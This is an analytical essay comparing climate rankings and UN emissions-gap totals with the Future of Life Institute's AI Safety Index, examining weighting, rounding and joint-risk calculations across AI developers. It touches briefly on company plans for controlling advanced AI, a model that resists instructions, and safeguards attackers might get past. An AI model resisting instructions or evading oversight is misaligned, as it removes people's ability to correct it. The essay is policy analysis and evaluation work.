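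More than half of the indicators in the Climate Change Performance Index compare countries with each other. The index's publishers point out that the leaders could still be doing too little, and that even if every country matched them the world would not avoid dangerous climate change. They therefore leave the first three places empty, a simple way to keep countries from presenting a high rank as proof that they are doing enough. In the 2027 edition, published in November 2026, Denmark ranks highest, in fourth place, followed by Lithuania and Luxembourg, according to Infobae's *España ocupa el puesto 14 del Índice de Desempeño Climático* (2026). The 2025 edition, quoted in NDTV's *Climate Change Performance Index 2025*, explains that no country did well enough in every category to earn a "very high" rating.

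Ranks can still exaggerate small differences. In the 2025 edition, only 1.6 points separated fifth place from tenth. India was tenth with 67.99 points. Two years later, according to Down To Earth's *COP31*, it had 60.85 points and was 28th, so it fell 18 places after losing about seven points.

A country can also rise in the ranking without doing anything. Austria moved up two places in the 2027 edition, and News.at's *CCPI 2027* gives two explanations. Greenpeace Austria said that other countries had got worse. The publishers had also switched from assessing 2030 emissions targets to 2035 ones. Austria has no 2035 target of its own, so they used the EU's new target, which earned Austria a better mark.

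Changing the weights can have the same effect. The Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor, in which NewClimate Institute and the campaign group Carbon Market Watch rate large companies' climate strategies, changed its weights in 2025. Suppose Company A scores 80% for disclosing its emissions and 40% for cutting them, and Company B scores 50% and 60%. With equal weights, Company A leads by 60% to 55%. If cutting emissions counts for three-quarters of the score, Company B leads by 57.5% to 50%, though neither company has changed. Raters have good reason to give cuts more weight than disclosure, as long as they rescore earlier years with the same weights.

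### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the best-known overall grades for AI developers. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, has published four editions since 2024. In early December, its home page still listed the summer 2026 edition, published in July, as current.

The institute chose nine companies, mainly by their positions on a public leaderboard of AI models in April 2026 and their continued investment in advanced systems. It required at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, up to 3 June 2026. Most of it came from public documents, news reports and published test results. The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

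Seven outside reviewers graded the evidence. They included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, the political scientist Robert Trager, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. Each reviewer gave letter grades only in the domains closest to their expertise. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain marks to get an overall score.

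| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
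| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The scale is the one American universities use, where an A is worth 4, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0, and a plus adds about 0.3 while a minus subtracts about 0.3.

All nine companies did badly on existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The reviewers thought even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored higher only because of their research and support for outside researchers. The companies differed more in other areas. Five of the nine had published a safety framework, and only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy.

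The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. OpenAI's updated framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and one reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments made in earlier versions of its framework. Another wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". On the Future of Life Institute's website, Russell says that companies once committed to release new systems only with appropriate safety measures, but now plan to release them even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

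Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic a C+ for its safety framework. Two months later, the company dropped its commitment to pause, yet its mark rose to a B- in the next edition. The reviewers had reasons for the higher mark, since they credited Anthropic with detailed thresholds, a named responsible officer and outside reviews of its risk reports. But anyone who looked only at the marks would conclude that Anthropic's commitments had simply improved.

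### What the letters are measured against

The institute gave its reviewers a grading scale based on "absolute performance standards", so a company's grade does not depend on how its rivals did. This is why no company got an A or a B overall. If the institute had graded on a curve, Anthropic would have received the top mark just for doing better than its rivals.

These standards are much less definite than a temperature limit. The institute showed the reviewers which parts of the EU's code of practice and of new laws in California, New York and Illinois applied to each domain, but told them to treat these as background and use their own judgment. It also set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain. A C+ therefore means a group of experts, on average, found a company's practices a little better than a C. It does not measure how likely the company's models are to cause harm, and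 two reviewers may have had different ideas of what a C requires.

Choosing their own weights let reviewers apply their expertise, but it led to uneven treatment. The reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had dropped bans on military use, but explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case. On governance, some reviewers saw little to assess at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that these companies had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a domain mark reflects agreement or an average of opposing views.

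The overall average also has weights that readers may not notice. Each domain counts for a sixth, but existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each existential safety indicator would count for 4.2% of the overall score and each information sharing indicator for 1.7%. Some of the information sharing indicators are questionable measures of safety. One records whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Another records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, which the institute organised, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it would be safe. A company could have careful safety practices and still reject the ban.

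The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and that it left out some important practices, such as protecting model weights, for lack of evidence. A developer with weak security could therefore get the same grade as one with strong security.

### When 0.03 points costs a grade

The institute gives a company a letter only when its score reaches the minimum for that letter. OpenAI scored 2.31 in the winter edition, just above the 2.3 needed for a C+. In the summer it scored 2.28 and got a C, though the results section of the report still lists the grade as a C+. xAI dropped two grades, from D to F, but its score fell about 17 times as far as OpenAI's, from 1.17 to 0.65.

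A higher rank doesn't always mean that a company has improved. Alibaba Cloud rose from eighth place to sixth while its score fell from 0.98 to 0.87, because the scores of DeepSeek and xAI fell further.

The same rounding affects the domain marks. If the letters in the table are converted back into numbers, Anthropic's six marks average 2.55, lower than its published 2.66. Alibaba Cloud averages 0.68 and Z.ai 0.57, which reverses their published order. An F is the least precise mark, since it covers everything from 0 to just under 0.7. The institute could solve this by publishing the domain scores as numbers.

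### Four ways to combine the same marks

The table below applies four rules to the index's domain marks, but only the first rule is the institute's. The table gives a range where the rounded letter marks leave the order uncertain.

| Developer | Average of six domains | Current harms count for half | Lowest domain mark | Any F means failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 1st | 1st | Joint 1st (D+) | 1st |
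| OpenAI | 2nd | 2nd | Joint 1st (D+) | 2nd |
| Google DeepMind | 3rd | 3rd | 3rd (D) | 3rd |
| Meta | 4th | 6th | Joint 4th (F) | Fails |
| Z.ai | 5th | 4th or 5th | Joint 4th (F) | Fails |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6th | 4th or 5th | Joint 4th (F) | Fails |
| xAI | 7th | 7th to 9th | Joint 4th (F) | Fails |
| DeepSeek | 8th | 7th or 8th | Joint 4th (F) | Fails |
| Mistral | 9th | 8th or 9th | Joint 4th (F) | Fails |

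Anthropic's letter is at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's. Changing the weights therefore can't reverse the order of these top three, except by exploiting small differences between scores that earned the same letter, such as OpenAI's slight lead on risk assessment. Critics of the institute's weights have little reason to dispute who came first, although they could still dispute the marks.

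Fourth place depends much more on the weights. Meta did better than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in most domains but worse on current harms, which covers safety test results, harmful incidents and military use. The climate index gives its largest weight to actual emissions, so a rater might reasonably want actual harms to dominate an AI grade. If current harms counted for half the grade, Meta would score 0.91 (half of its 0.7 on current harms plus half of its 1.12 average in the other five domains), Alibaba Cloud 1.09 and Z.ai 1.02. Meta would stay behind both even after allowing for rounding in the letter grades.

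Using the lowest mark as the overall grade gives Anthropic and OpenAI the same grade, and Meta the same grade as Mistral, which failed five of the six domains. Existential safety is the lowest mark, or equal lowest, for every company in the index, so the rule ranks the companies on that domain alone. The rule also magnifies marking errors. If a company deserves a C in all six domains and each mark independently has a one in ten chance of being a grade too low, there is a 47% chance that at least one mark, and therefore the overall grade, is too low.

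A veto is less drastic because it does not change the averages of the companies that pass. But its effect depends on where the rater puts the pass mark. Three companies pass if only an F is a failure, but none do if anything below a C- is. The veto would also give decisive power to the domain with the least agreement about standards. The institute says that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address existential risk strategy.

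Despite these faults, the lowest mark and the veto have an advantage over an average, which lets good performance in one domain make up for bad performance in another. Such offsetting is partly right for climate, where paying for cuts abroad can replace some cuts at home. It is much harder to defend for AI. Publishing its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives its models) does not make a company better at controlling a model that resists instructions.

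Averaging also encourages companies to improve wherever it is easiest. The institute's website lists ways for companies to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort". If Meta raised its information sharing mark from D+ to B-, its overall score would rise by about 0.23, the same as for an equal improvement in existential safety. Publishing more documents would probably take a few months, while developing a credible plan for controlling very advanced systems might take years of research.

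A compromise would be to average the marks but cap the overall grade at, say, one full letter above the lowest domain. Anthropic's lowest mark is a D+, so its cap would be a C+ and its grade would stay the same. Meta's lowest mark is an F, so its cap would be a D and its grade would fall slightly from a D+. A company with an F in one domain and As in all the others would also get a D, so its strengths would still raise its grade but could not fully offset the failure.

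### Why the ranking differs from SaferAI's

In Stelling and colleagues' study of twelve safety frameworks, Meta came one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the AI Safety Index puts Google DeepMind well ahead. The two rankings agree on the order of the other companies they share, with Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last. The index leaves out G42, which came third in the study, and adds four companies that have no framework to score.

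The index's wider range of evidence can't be the whole explanation, because Google DeepMind also outscored Meta in the safety frameworks domain, C to C-.

The reviewers used SaferAI's set of indicators and some of its evidence, but did their own scoring. They praised Google DeepMind for linking its thresholds to RAND's security levels. They praised Meta for its analysis of how harm might occur, but found its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate. In the study, each of 65 criteria had a fixed weight, so one such weakness could lower Meta's score only by a limited amount. A reviewer who could choose the weights might count it heavily. Google DeepMind also published a new version of its framework in April 2026, after the study but before the index's evidence cutoff. Any of these differences could account for a one-point gap, so it would be a mistake to read much into it.

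### One grade or a profile

A single grade has the advantage that people read it. Journalists who covered the 2027 climate index mostly reported ranks, and some put them in their headlines, as in Deutschlandfunk's *Deutschland liegt in neuem Klimaschutz-Index nur noch auf Rang 25* (2026). Axios's report on the AI Safety Index gave the companies' overall grades and their changes in position. The institute wants its index to put reputational pressure on companies, and a table of 54 letter grades would be much less useful for that.

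A single grade can make very different performances look alike. Germany is 25th overall, but ninth for energy use and 36th for its national climate policy. A German minister could learn more from those two numbers than from the overall rank. In the AI index, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have almost identical overall scores, but Z.ai got an F for governance and Alibaba Cloud a D-. The overall grade also hides the rater's decisions, since few readers will know that a different weighting would have moved Meta down two places.

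The alternative is to publish a profile, a set of separate marks with no total. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* proposes one with seven criteria, each graded from A to F. A profile is harder to misread because readers interested in security or governance can go straight to that mark. Raters also don't have to claim that a certain amount of transparency is worth a certain amount of testing, which nobody has good evidence for.

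But a profile leaves readers to weight the marks themselves, and many will just count the good marks and the bad ones, which weights them all equally. It also doesn't show which failures are dangerous and which are minor. Companies can also quote only the marks they like. Anthropic, for example, could truthfully advertise its B+ for information sharing and leave out its D+ for existential safety. If its marks are averages, a profile can hide disagreement between reviewers as effectively as a single grade can.

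For AI developers, a rater could keep most of the benefits of both approaches by always publishing the overall grade with the lowest mark. Anthropic's result would then read "C+ overall, D+ for existential safety", which fits in a headline. A journalist could still drop the second half, but the company could no longer blame the rater for the omission, and anyone who checked the source would see the weakness immediately. The rater should also link to the full profile, with numbers instead of letters and a calculator that lets readers set their own weights. The calculator would pose little risk to companies whose rank holds under almost any weights, like the top three in the index.

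## Judging whether all the pledges together are enough

Accurate grades for every country and company would not show whether the world as a whole is doing enough, because small countries might earn most of the good grades and large emitters most of the bad ones. Under the Paris Agreement, analysts answer that question by adding up the pledges. Each autumn, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes a total in its Emissions Gap Report, and the secretariat of the UN climate convention publishes one in a synthesis of NDCs.

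### Adding up the pledges

The details vary between groups, but the calculation usually goes like this:

1. Convert each NDC into tonnes of emissions in the target year, now usually 2035.
2. Use projected emissions under current policies for any country without a pledge. The Climate Action Tracker also does this when a country's pledge is weaker than its projection, since a government is unlikely to raise emissions just to use up its allowance.
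3. Add the countries together, along with international aviation and shipping, which belong to no single country.
4. Subtract the emissions that a pathway for 1.5°C or 2°C allows in that year. The difference is the emissions gap.
5. Extend the total to the end of the century, often by assuming that countries keep making a similar effort, and use a climate model to estimate the warming.

Suppose the world consists of three countries, all invented, whose emissions for 2035 are in billions of tonnes:

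| Country | Pledge | Projection under current policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 25 |
| B | 24 | 21 |
| C | None | 10 |

The pledges add up to 51 billion tonnes (20 + 21 + 10), and current policies lead to 56 billion. If the 1.5°C pathway allows 36 billion, the pledges exceed it by 15 billion tonnes, and governments can close that gap only by promising more. They can close the 5-billion-tonne gap between policies and pledges by keeping the promises they have already made.

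If Country A now withdraws its pledge, analysts have to use its projected emissions instead. The pledges then add up to 56 billion tonnes, so the gap between policies and pledges disappears and the gap between pledges and the goal grows to 20 billion. Governments appear fully on track to meet their pledges, although nobody has cut any emissions.

Something similar happened in 2026. The gap between pledges and policies seemed to narrow, but Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that UNEP attributed this largely to the United States leaving the Paris Agreement, after which UNEP replaced the US pledge with a projection based on current policies. Apart from that change, governments made little overall progress in aligning their policies with their pledges.

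### The UN's latest totals

In its latest report, published on 21 October 2026, UNEP concluded that the world can no longer limit its overshoot of 1.5°C to 0.1°C, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). UNEP therefore replaced its 1.5°C benchmark with a "lowest possible" overshoot scenario, in which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100.

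To follow that path, countries would have to cut emissions 18% from their 2025 level by 2030 and 45% by 2035. Fully implementing their new NDCs would cut emissions 5–8% by 2030 and 11–15% by 2035. Even if countries met the pledges that depend on outside support, emissions in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes above the new 1.5°C path and 6 billion above the 2°C path, according to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reproduces much of UNEP's summary. The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025.

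Against the old benchmark, the 1.5°C gap would have been 25 billion tonnes. The other 9 billion disappeared because UNEP switched from a scenario in which deep cuts started in 2020 to one in which they start in 2025. The switch was reasonable, since cuts can no longer start in 2020. But the new scenario leads to higher temperatures for decades and requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, which may not be possible. UNEP published both figures, so readers can see that governments did not bring about this improvement.

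The warming estimates depend on which promises analysts count:

| If countries… | UNEP | Climate Action Tracker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| continue current policies | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| meet their NDCs | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| also meet long-term targets that are formally submitted and binding | – | 2.1°C |
| meet every target, including all net zero targets | 2.1°C | 1.9°C |

The two columns are not directly comparable. UNEP gives the level that warming has a 66% chance of staying below, while the Climate Action Tracker gives a median, which warming is as likely to exceed as not. The margins are also wide. The Climate Action Tracker's range for current policies is 2.2°C to 3.4°C. In NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026), Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the UNEP report, says the outlook was worse than a year earlier because the US withdrew and researchers raised their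 estimates of past emissions.

The UN climate secretariat's synthesis followed on 27 October. It covers 127 NDCs from 154 parties that produce 71% of global emissions (the EU and its 27 member states submit one NDC jointly). The Straits Times' *World’s climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what’s needed* (2026) reports that these pledges would cut global emissions to 6% below their 2019 level by 2035, or 9% if countries also met their conditional targets. The estimate a year earlier was 10%, but that estimate relied on modelling for many missing pledges and still counted the United States. Business Standard's *Current climate pledges will cut emissions by just 6% by 2035* (2026) adds that meeting both the NDCs and the long-term targets would limit warming to 1.7–2.3°C.

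UNEP measures its 11–15% from 2025 and the secretariat its 6–9% from 2019, so the two ranges are closer than they look. UNEP found that emissions grew by about 0.8% a year over the past decade, which implies roughly 56 billion tonnes in 2019. On that basis, UNEP's range equals about 7–11% below 2019 levels.

The Straits Times' headline compares the 6% cut the pledges would deliver with the 60% cut in older 1.5°C scenarios, which makes the pledges a tenth of what is required. UNEP's new benchmark is equivalent to a cut of about 42% from 2019, so the pledges would deliver a seventh of what it requires. Anyone who quotes such a fraction should state both the benchmark and the base year.

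### Pledges that are fair one by one

Each country's pledge can be defensible while the pledges together fall short. *The new NDCs for 2035* (2026), by the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, compared the new pledges with several ways of allocating the necessary cuts. It found only five in line with any of the allocations for 1.5°C, while almost all matched at least one of the allocations for staying below 2°C. But PBL warned that total emissions could still be too high if different pledges match different allocations, because each country can pick the one that suits it. The same-effort test in the Climate Action Tracker's ratings deals with this problem.

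The total can also hide how easy some pledges are to keep. UNEP expects only six G20 members to meet their unconditional 2030 targets under current policies: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Türkiye. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) pointed out that countries on track typically set targets that allow much higher emissions than current trends would produce.

### Discounting promises that look doubtful

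A net zero target for 2050 or later lowers the warming estimate as soon as a government announces it, decades before anyone can check whether the government will meet it. In 2023 Rogelj and colleagues, in the journal *Science*, recalculated the estimate according to how credible each target was. They applied three tests to 35 net zero targets:

- whether the target was legally binding;
- whether the government had a credible plan for meeting it;
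- whether current policies already put emissions on a downward path over the next decade.

The researchers then rated their confidence in each target as higher, lower or much lower. About 90% of the targets fell into the two weaker groups. Their central estimate of warming was about 2.6°C with current policies alone, about 1.7°C when they counted every target in full, and about 2.4°C when they counted only the higher-confidence targets. Leaving out the weaker targets therefore removed most of the benefit that net zero targets seemed to provide.

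This method is deliberately crude. It counts a target fully or not at all, although a government that misses net zero might still cut its emissions substantially. An analyst could instead count part of each pledge. If current policies lead to emissions of 50 million tonnes, the pledge is 10 million, and the analyst thinks it has a 25% chance of success, the total would include 40 million. But nobody has good evidence for the 25%, and readers might think the result is more precise than it is. Showing the estimate with and without the doubtful targets avoids that problem. The Climate Action Tracker does a milder version of this by giving separate warming estimates for binding long-term targets (2.1°C) and all announced targets (1.9°C).

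### Why AI pledges have no total

Developers' safety commitments have no common unit like tonnes of emissions, but one possible total is the chance that at least one developer causes a disaster. The numbers below are invented to show how this total would behave.

Suppose that five developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and that the risks are independent. The chance that all five avoid one is 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, so the chance of at least one disaster is 4.9%. If one of the developers is careless and has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one disaster rises to 13.5%.

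| Yearly risk at each developer | Joint risk |
| --- | --- |
| Five at 1% | 4.9% |
| Four at 1%, one at 10% | 13.5% |
| Four at 0.5%, one at 10% | 11.8% |
| Four at 1%, one at 5% | 8.7% |

If the four careful developers halved their risks, the total would barely change, and if they eliminated them, the total would still be 10%. A country can make up for another's emissions by removing carbon from the air or paying for cuts abroad, but a developer can't offset another's risk by reducing its own below zero.

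Raters can't add up the risks from developers' commitments, because no developer states a probability of severe harm, and nobody can reliably convert a promise about testing or security into one. With those probabilities, a rater could add up risks almost as easily as tonnes of emissions, because when the probabilities are small, the joint risk is close to their sum, which is 14% in the careless case.

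The risks are also unlikely to be independent. If all five developers rely on the same flawed test, they may all miss the same danger. In the extreme case where a single cause is behind every failure, either all five have a disaster or none does. The chance of at least one disaster is then only 1%, but all five would happen at once. With the careless developer, the chance is 10%. So for the same individual risks, the chance of at least one disaster can be anywhere from the largest single risk to the sum of them all.

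A shared weakness may instead add to the developers' separate risks. For example, if there is also a 2% chance that someone finds a way past a safeguard all five use, the joint risk in the first case rises from 4.9% to 6.8%.

Copying safeguards can also help. If the careless developer adopted the others' methods and cut its risk from 10% to 2%, the joint risk would fall from 13.5% to 5.9%. Whether copying lowers the joint risk overall depends on how weak the developer's own methods were and how easily an attacker could reuse a trick that worked on another developer. A rater should therefore record which developers depend on the same tests, suppliers or safeguards.

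Misuse differs from accidents because someone who wants help building a weapon can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. Stricter rules at four developers therefore achieve little if a fifth offers an equally capable model without them. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer called public goods of this kind "weakest-link", because the least effort determines how much protection everyone gets, and contrasted them with "best-shot" goods, where the greatest effort matters. Safety research is closer to best-shot, since one company's published discovery can help all the others. Adding the pledges into a single total would therefore not suit accidents, misuse and research alike.

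### Reporting coverage and the weakest pledge

Without a total, a rater can still report how much of the industry the pledges cover. The Net Zero Tracker does this for countries by reporting the share of world emissions, population and GDP under national net zero targets. The GDP share doesn't measure how strong the targets are or how many tonnes of emissions they would save. It also depends heavily on a few large countries, as the drop in coverage after the US withdrawal showed.

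An AI rater could publish three measures, a proposal based on this practice and on the joint-risk calculation:

- **Developers covered:** how many of a fixed list of developers have a published safety framework.
- **Share of the frontier:** how many of the most capable models, or how much of the computing power for training them, those developers hold.
- **Weakest pledge:** the lowest mark among the covered developers, with the names of those that have no pledge.

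The summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index contains enough information for two of them. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had no framework, and xAI had the lowest grade, a D, among the companies that had one. A headline could be "Five of nine leading developers have a safety framework; the weakest gets a D".

The share of the frontier is harder to measure. A rater could easily count the models near the top of a public leaderboard, but this would miss models that developers use only internally and overstate the share of a company that releases many versions of one model. Counting only each company's best model avoids the second problem. Computing power is a better guide to who could build the next dangerous model, but outsiders have to estimate it from chip purchases and data centres. Companies also use their chips to serve customers or rent them out. A rater could publish both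 shares, with a range for computing power.

Even an accurate share can be falsely reassuring. Suppose the careless developer in the illustration has 10% of the computing power and no pledge, and the other four have 90% and good pledges. Coverage is then 90%, but the uncovered developer accounts for 10 of the 14 percentage points of risk. A country with 1% of the world's emissions can do only about 1% of the climate damage, but a developer's risk is not tied to its size in the same way. The rater therefore needs to publish the weakest pledge next to the coverage figure.

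The list should include only developers whose models could plausibly cause severe harm. Otherwise a small company with a harmless model and no safety policy would always be the weakest, which would make the measure useless. Keeping the list fixed between editions would also make withdrawals visible, as it does in the Net Zero Tracker.

Raters could apply Rogelj's idea here too by reporting coverage twice, first counting every developer with a framework, then counting only those whose framework names a test, a required action and a deadline for each threshold. The difference would show how much of the coverage consists of vague promises.

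### Whether criticism makes governments promise more

Raters hope that publicity will push governments to improve, but the recent record is discouraging. The Climate Action Tracker has graded governments since 2009, and in November 2026 it concluded that their collective action had essentially stalled for five years. Mexico is the only G20 country whose latest plan strengthens its 2030 target. IEA's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* (2026) compared the new pledges with the previous round and reached the conclusion in its title. A year earlier, Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*, reported a warning from the head of UNEP that new plans "barely move the needle" on warming.

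This doesn't prove that ratings have no effect. Pledges might have been even weaker without them, and there is no way to check. There is better evidence that climate policies work. UNEP's analysis of more than 220 policy evaluations found that carbon taxes and emissions trading were associated with emissions 5–13% lower than they would have been otherwise.

Experiments offer some support for public criticism. *Shaming Paris* (Melnick and Smith, 2025) cites research by Tingley and Tomz in which shaming by other countries increased public support for climate commitments, and studies in which policymakers considered "naming and shaming" an adequate way to sustain cooperation. But public support and policymakers' opinions don't necessarily lead to stronger pledges.

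The paper itself contributes a mathematical model of why a government might respond perversely. In the model, cutting emissions is cheaper for a Green party than for a Brown party. The party in power sets a national pledge, an election follows, and the winner decides how much to cut. Other countries shame the winner if its cuts seem to fall short of the pledge.

A simplified version with invented numbers and no errors in measuring emissions shows how this works. Each party's payoff from a cut of size a is a − (λ/2)a², where λ is how burdensome the party finds cuts. The Green party has a λ of 0.05 and would cut 20 units, while the Brown party has a λ of 0.1 and would cut 10. The median voter has the same payoff formula with a λ of 0.075, and prefers the Browns' policy because it gives a payoff of 6.25, compared with 5 from the Greens' policy.

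Suppose being shamed lowers either party's payoff by 0.5, and the Browns, while in power, pledge a cut of 24. The Greens would meet this pledge if they won, since cutting only 20 would improve their payoff by just 0.4. The Browns would cut 10 and accept the shame, because meeting the pledge would lower their payoff by 9.8. The voter's payoff from a Green victory falls to 2.4, so the pledge makes the Browns more attractive. A party that cares mainly about winning can therefore announce an ambitious target that it does not intend to meet.

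The shame does lead the Greens to cut 24 instead of 20. It would influence the Browns too if the pledge were only 13, which would cost them 0.45 to meet. Criticism works in this model when the pledge is slightly beyond what the government would do anyway. The penalty is the same for a narrow miss and a huge one, so raters have reason to publish how far a pledger has fallen short, as well as whether it has.

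The clearest example of assessments changing a government's obligations is probably the Dutch climate case of 2019, which used fairness studies. But there the pressure came from a court that could give orders, and embarrassment alone may put much less pressure on a government.

### Is Paris a poor model if leaving costs nothing?

Some writers on AI safety think the field has learned too little from three decades of climate governance. They concede that it has not worked especially well, but value its experience in getting institutions to act before the harm is visible. A critic could answer that AI governance should not copy the Paris Agreement, because a country can leave it whenever keeping its promises becomes inconvenient.

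The United States has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement twice. It had to give a year's notice but faced no penalty, and in 2021 it was able to rejoin within weeks. According to NDTV, US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, though UNEP attributed the rise to higher electricity demand and a rebound in coal power, not to the withdrawal. The economist William Nordhaus argued in 2015 that voluntary climate agreements encourage countries to benefit from others' cuts without making their own. He proposed a "climate club" whose members would charge tariffs on imports from non-members to make staying out expensive.

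One reply is that binding targets did not stop countries from leaving either. Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol while far from meeting its limit and faced no penalty. Stronger penalties might have held Canada to its promise, but they might also have kept it from joining.

The US exit from the Paris Agreement has not led to a general collapse. All G20 members except the United States, Argentina and Saudi Arabia have submitted plans with targets for 2035. The agreement seems sturdier than critics feared, although many of those plans are weak.

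This reply is less reassuring for AI. If one country leaves, the others' cuts still reduce warming, but one careless developer could account for most of the joint risk. A developer that drops a costly safeguard may also gain customers from those that keep theirs, giving those competitors a reason to drop theirs too. Several frameworks already let companies weaken their safeguards in response to competitors. A developer can also drop a promise immediately by publishing a new version of its framework, without giving a year's notice.

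The critic is therefore right about enforcement. But analysts could show how much the US withdrawal changed the total only because they had already recorded and quantified the US pledge. A rater that publishes coverage and the weakest pledge could do the same when a developer leaves. The rater couldn't penalize the developer, but it could inform those who can. For example, a government could buy AI services only from developers whose frameworks remain in force, and a cloud provider could require such a framework before renting out enough chips to train a frontier model. A developer that abandoned its commitments would then lose contracts or computing power, much as a country outside Nordhaus's club would lose trade.
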